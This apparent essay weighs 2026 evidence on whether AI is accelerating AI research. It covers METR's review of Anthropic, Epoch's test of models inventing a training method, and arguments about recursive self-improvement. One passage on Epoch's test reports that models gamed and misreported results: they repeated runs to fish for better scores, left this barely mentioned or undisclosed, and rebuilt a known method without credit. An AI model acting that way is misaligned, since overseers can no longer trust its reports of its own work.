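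METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. Its scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that from the public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying pace. The evidence also includes models that Anthropic hasn't released, which make that reading hard to defend.

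The result depends on the method more than the confidence interval shows. With other reasonable choices in the analysis, METR's estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

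As with any such index, scores may also have risen faster only because points near the top of the scale are easier to gain. Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation too, and the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The result is weak evidence for any exact speedup factor, but it is still good evidence that something sped up, because nearly all the estimates are above 1 and METR reached the same conclusion from the interviews and internal data.

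### How much of the speedup came from AI

A company can speed up for reasons other than AI, such as hiring more people or buying more chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration, though it thought causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it called this estimate substantially uncertain.

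On a simple reading, the pace has gone from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without that contribution the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The full effect may be larger, because Anthropic's researchers were already using some AI during the comparison period.

Other figures for AI's effect on research are much higher, but they measure different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts the amount of code and not its quality. In a July post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa nevertheless argued that under standard economic assumptions the figure implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

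A claim that AI makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive has also circulated. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines this to mean that the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI assistance and having none, but with all its technical employees doing four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. The post describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

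These numbers can differ widely and still be consistent. Suppose 50% of the time on a research project goes to programming, 40% to waiting for experiments and 10% to working out what to try. If AI makes the programming eight times as fast and changes nothing else, the project takes 56% as long as before, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the programming took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

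METR also tried a more direct method in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly giving participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight working hours to speed up a program for training a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Random assignment matters because better researchers might otherwise choose better tools, and we couldn't separate the effect of the tool from the researcher's skill. But this was a pilot with one task, and it compared a newer AI with an older one, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

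Even the phrase "twice as fast" is easily repeated without its conditions. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that METR was describing capabilities on well-specified tasks. Progress on such tasks may not carry over to the rest of Anthropic's work. In March 2026, for example, METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

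### Evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before METR published. METR says Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

METR published a list of what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on these points more than METR would like. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, but it would have let other researchers say which interpretation they preferred and why.

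Trust in METR depends partly on its independence. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions.

The public had already seen one example of how much a summary can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic published a report that put AI's speedup of its research at less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

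The uncertainty range runs from 1.3 to 3, so Anthropic could be on either side of two. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses the pace of research as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, now at METR, read the November report as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

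### Asking AI to invent a training method

A month before METR's report, Epoch AI published a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI can discover a new machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers had recently found.

The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Epoch chose GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had ever seen the SDPO paper. It gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The models had to do everything themselves, from thinking of ideas to running the experiments and deciding what to try next.

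Neither model came close to matching SDPO's improvement over the existing technique. On a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of that improvement, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar running times and excluded gains from outside the scope of the task. Even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

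Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping good scores. Some runs score higher than others by chance. If a useless method's scores typically vary by one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Fable 5 described some of its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its own. A company using such agents would have to pay people to check their claims, which would cancel some of the time saved.

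The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data, so their task was mostly to implement a known idea. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging its source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original paper's results, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text. Coming up with good ideas was therefore not the only obstacle.

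The test is demanding because it compares each model with a published human success. Many human researchers with the same budget would presumably also fail to invent something as good as SDPO. The test also covers only one technique, although an experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect had a similar result. Agents tried to improve a fixed measure of performance, and none produced a fundamentally new method. The ingredients that worked best resembled ones already in the literature.

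### Why both results can hold

METR measured how fast a company improves its models when people and AI work together, while Epoch measured what AI can invent without people. In the research project example, AI nearly doubled the pace without contributing any ideas. A company can likewise go much faster while its employees still choose the direction.

METR's findings fit this explanation. It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on Epoch's test but could still do useful development work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI's researchers used it for debugging, improving training systems and running experiments. Such work can advance a project even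 when it uses only known methods.

The two organizations also tested different systems. Epoch's main comparison used models that were several months old by the time METR finished, while METR saw data on models Anthropic hadn't released. AI companies can also run their own agents with far more computation than an outside group can.

Part of the apparent conflict comes from the term "recursive self-improvement", which some people use for any loop in which AI helps to build better AI, even one that includes thousands of human employees. The Decoder describes *full* recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing its own successor without human help, which Anthropic said in June 2026 had not happened yet. METR's result is evidence that AI is helping to build better AI, and Epoch's is evidence that full recursive self-improvement isn't happening. The 2008 argument was mainly about the full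 kind, since Yudkowsky's AI redesigned itself. But if AI's help speeds up research enough, it could bring full recursive self-improvement sooner.

### What has evidence now

Of the three parts of the 2008 claim, speed has the clearest evidence. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled within about a year, which is far slower than a takeoff in weeks or hours but faster than some well-informed people expected. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as Mowshowitz notes. If the pace doubled again every year, in late 2030 Anthropic would make as much progress in about 11 days as it made in a year before the first doubling. Nobody has evidence that the pace will keep doubling, but the calculation shows that a process can start slowly by Yudkowsky's standards and still reach the speeds he described.

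The evidence on locality is mixed. The acceleration happened at a large company with enormous data centres, not in a small project, and the leading models of rival companies score within a few points of each other on Epoch's index. METR's estimate is higher for Anthropic alone than for all developers together, but METR's explanations for the gap are about measurement, so the gap isn't good evidence that Anthropic is pulling ahead.

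Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the hidden information could speed up other developers. If so, improvements do carry over from one AI project to another, as Hanson expected. Yudkowsky had thought they wouldn't, because every project's design would be different. But a company can still keep its improvements secret, and a large enough speedup could turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one before its rivals caught up.

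We know least about diminishing returns. METR found no clear bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, this finding applied to the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, so outsiders can't tell whether METR looked for bottlenecks in the right places. In the research project described earlier, the largest bottleneck would be the wait for experiments, which better programming would not shorten.

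A single doubling of the pace is also compatible with every curve in the table of returns. AI may have sped up only the parts of research that were easy to speed up, in which case the pace will level off after a one-time gain. Or the resulting better models may speed up research even more. METR or somebody else would have to measure the pace again on the same scale to find out which is happening. If Anthropic's progress in late 2027 is still about twice the old rate, that would count against a self-sustaining loop. If it is four times the old rate, and spending on chips and staff hasn't grown any faster than before, that would support Yudkowsky's argument.
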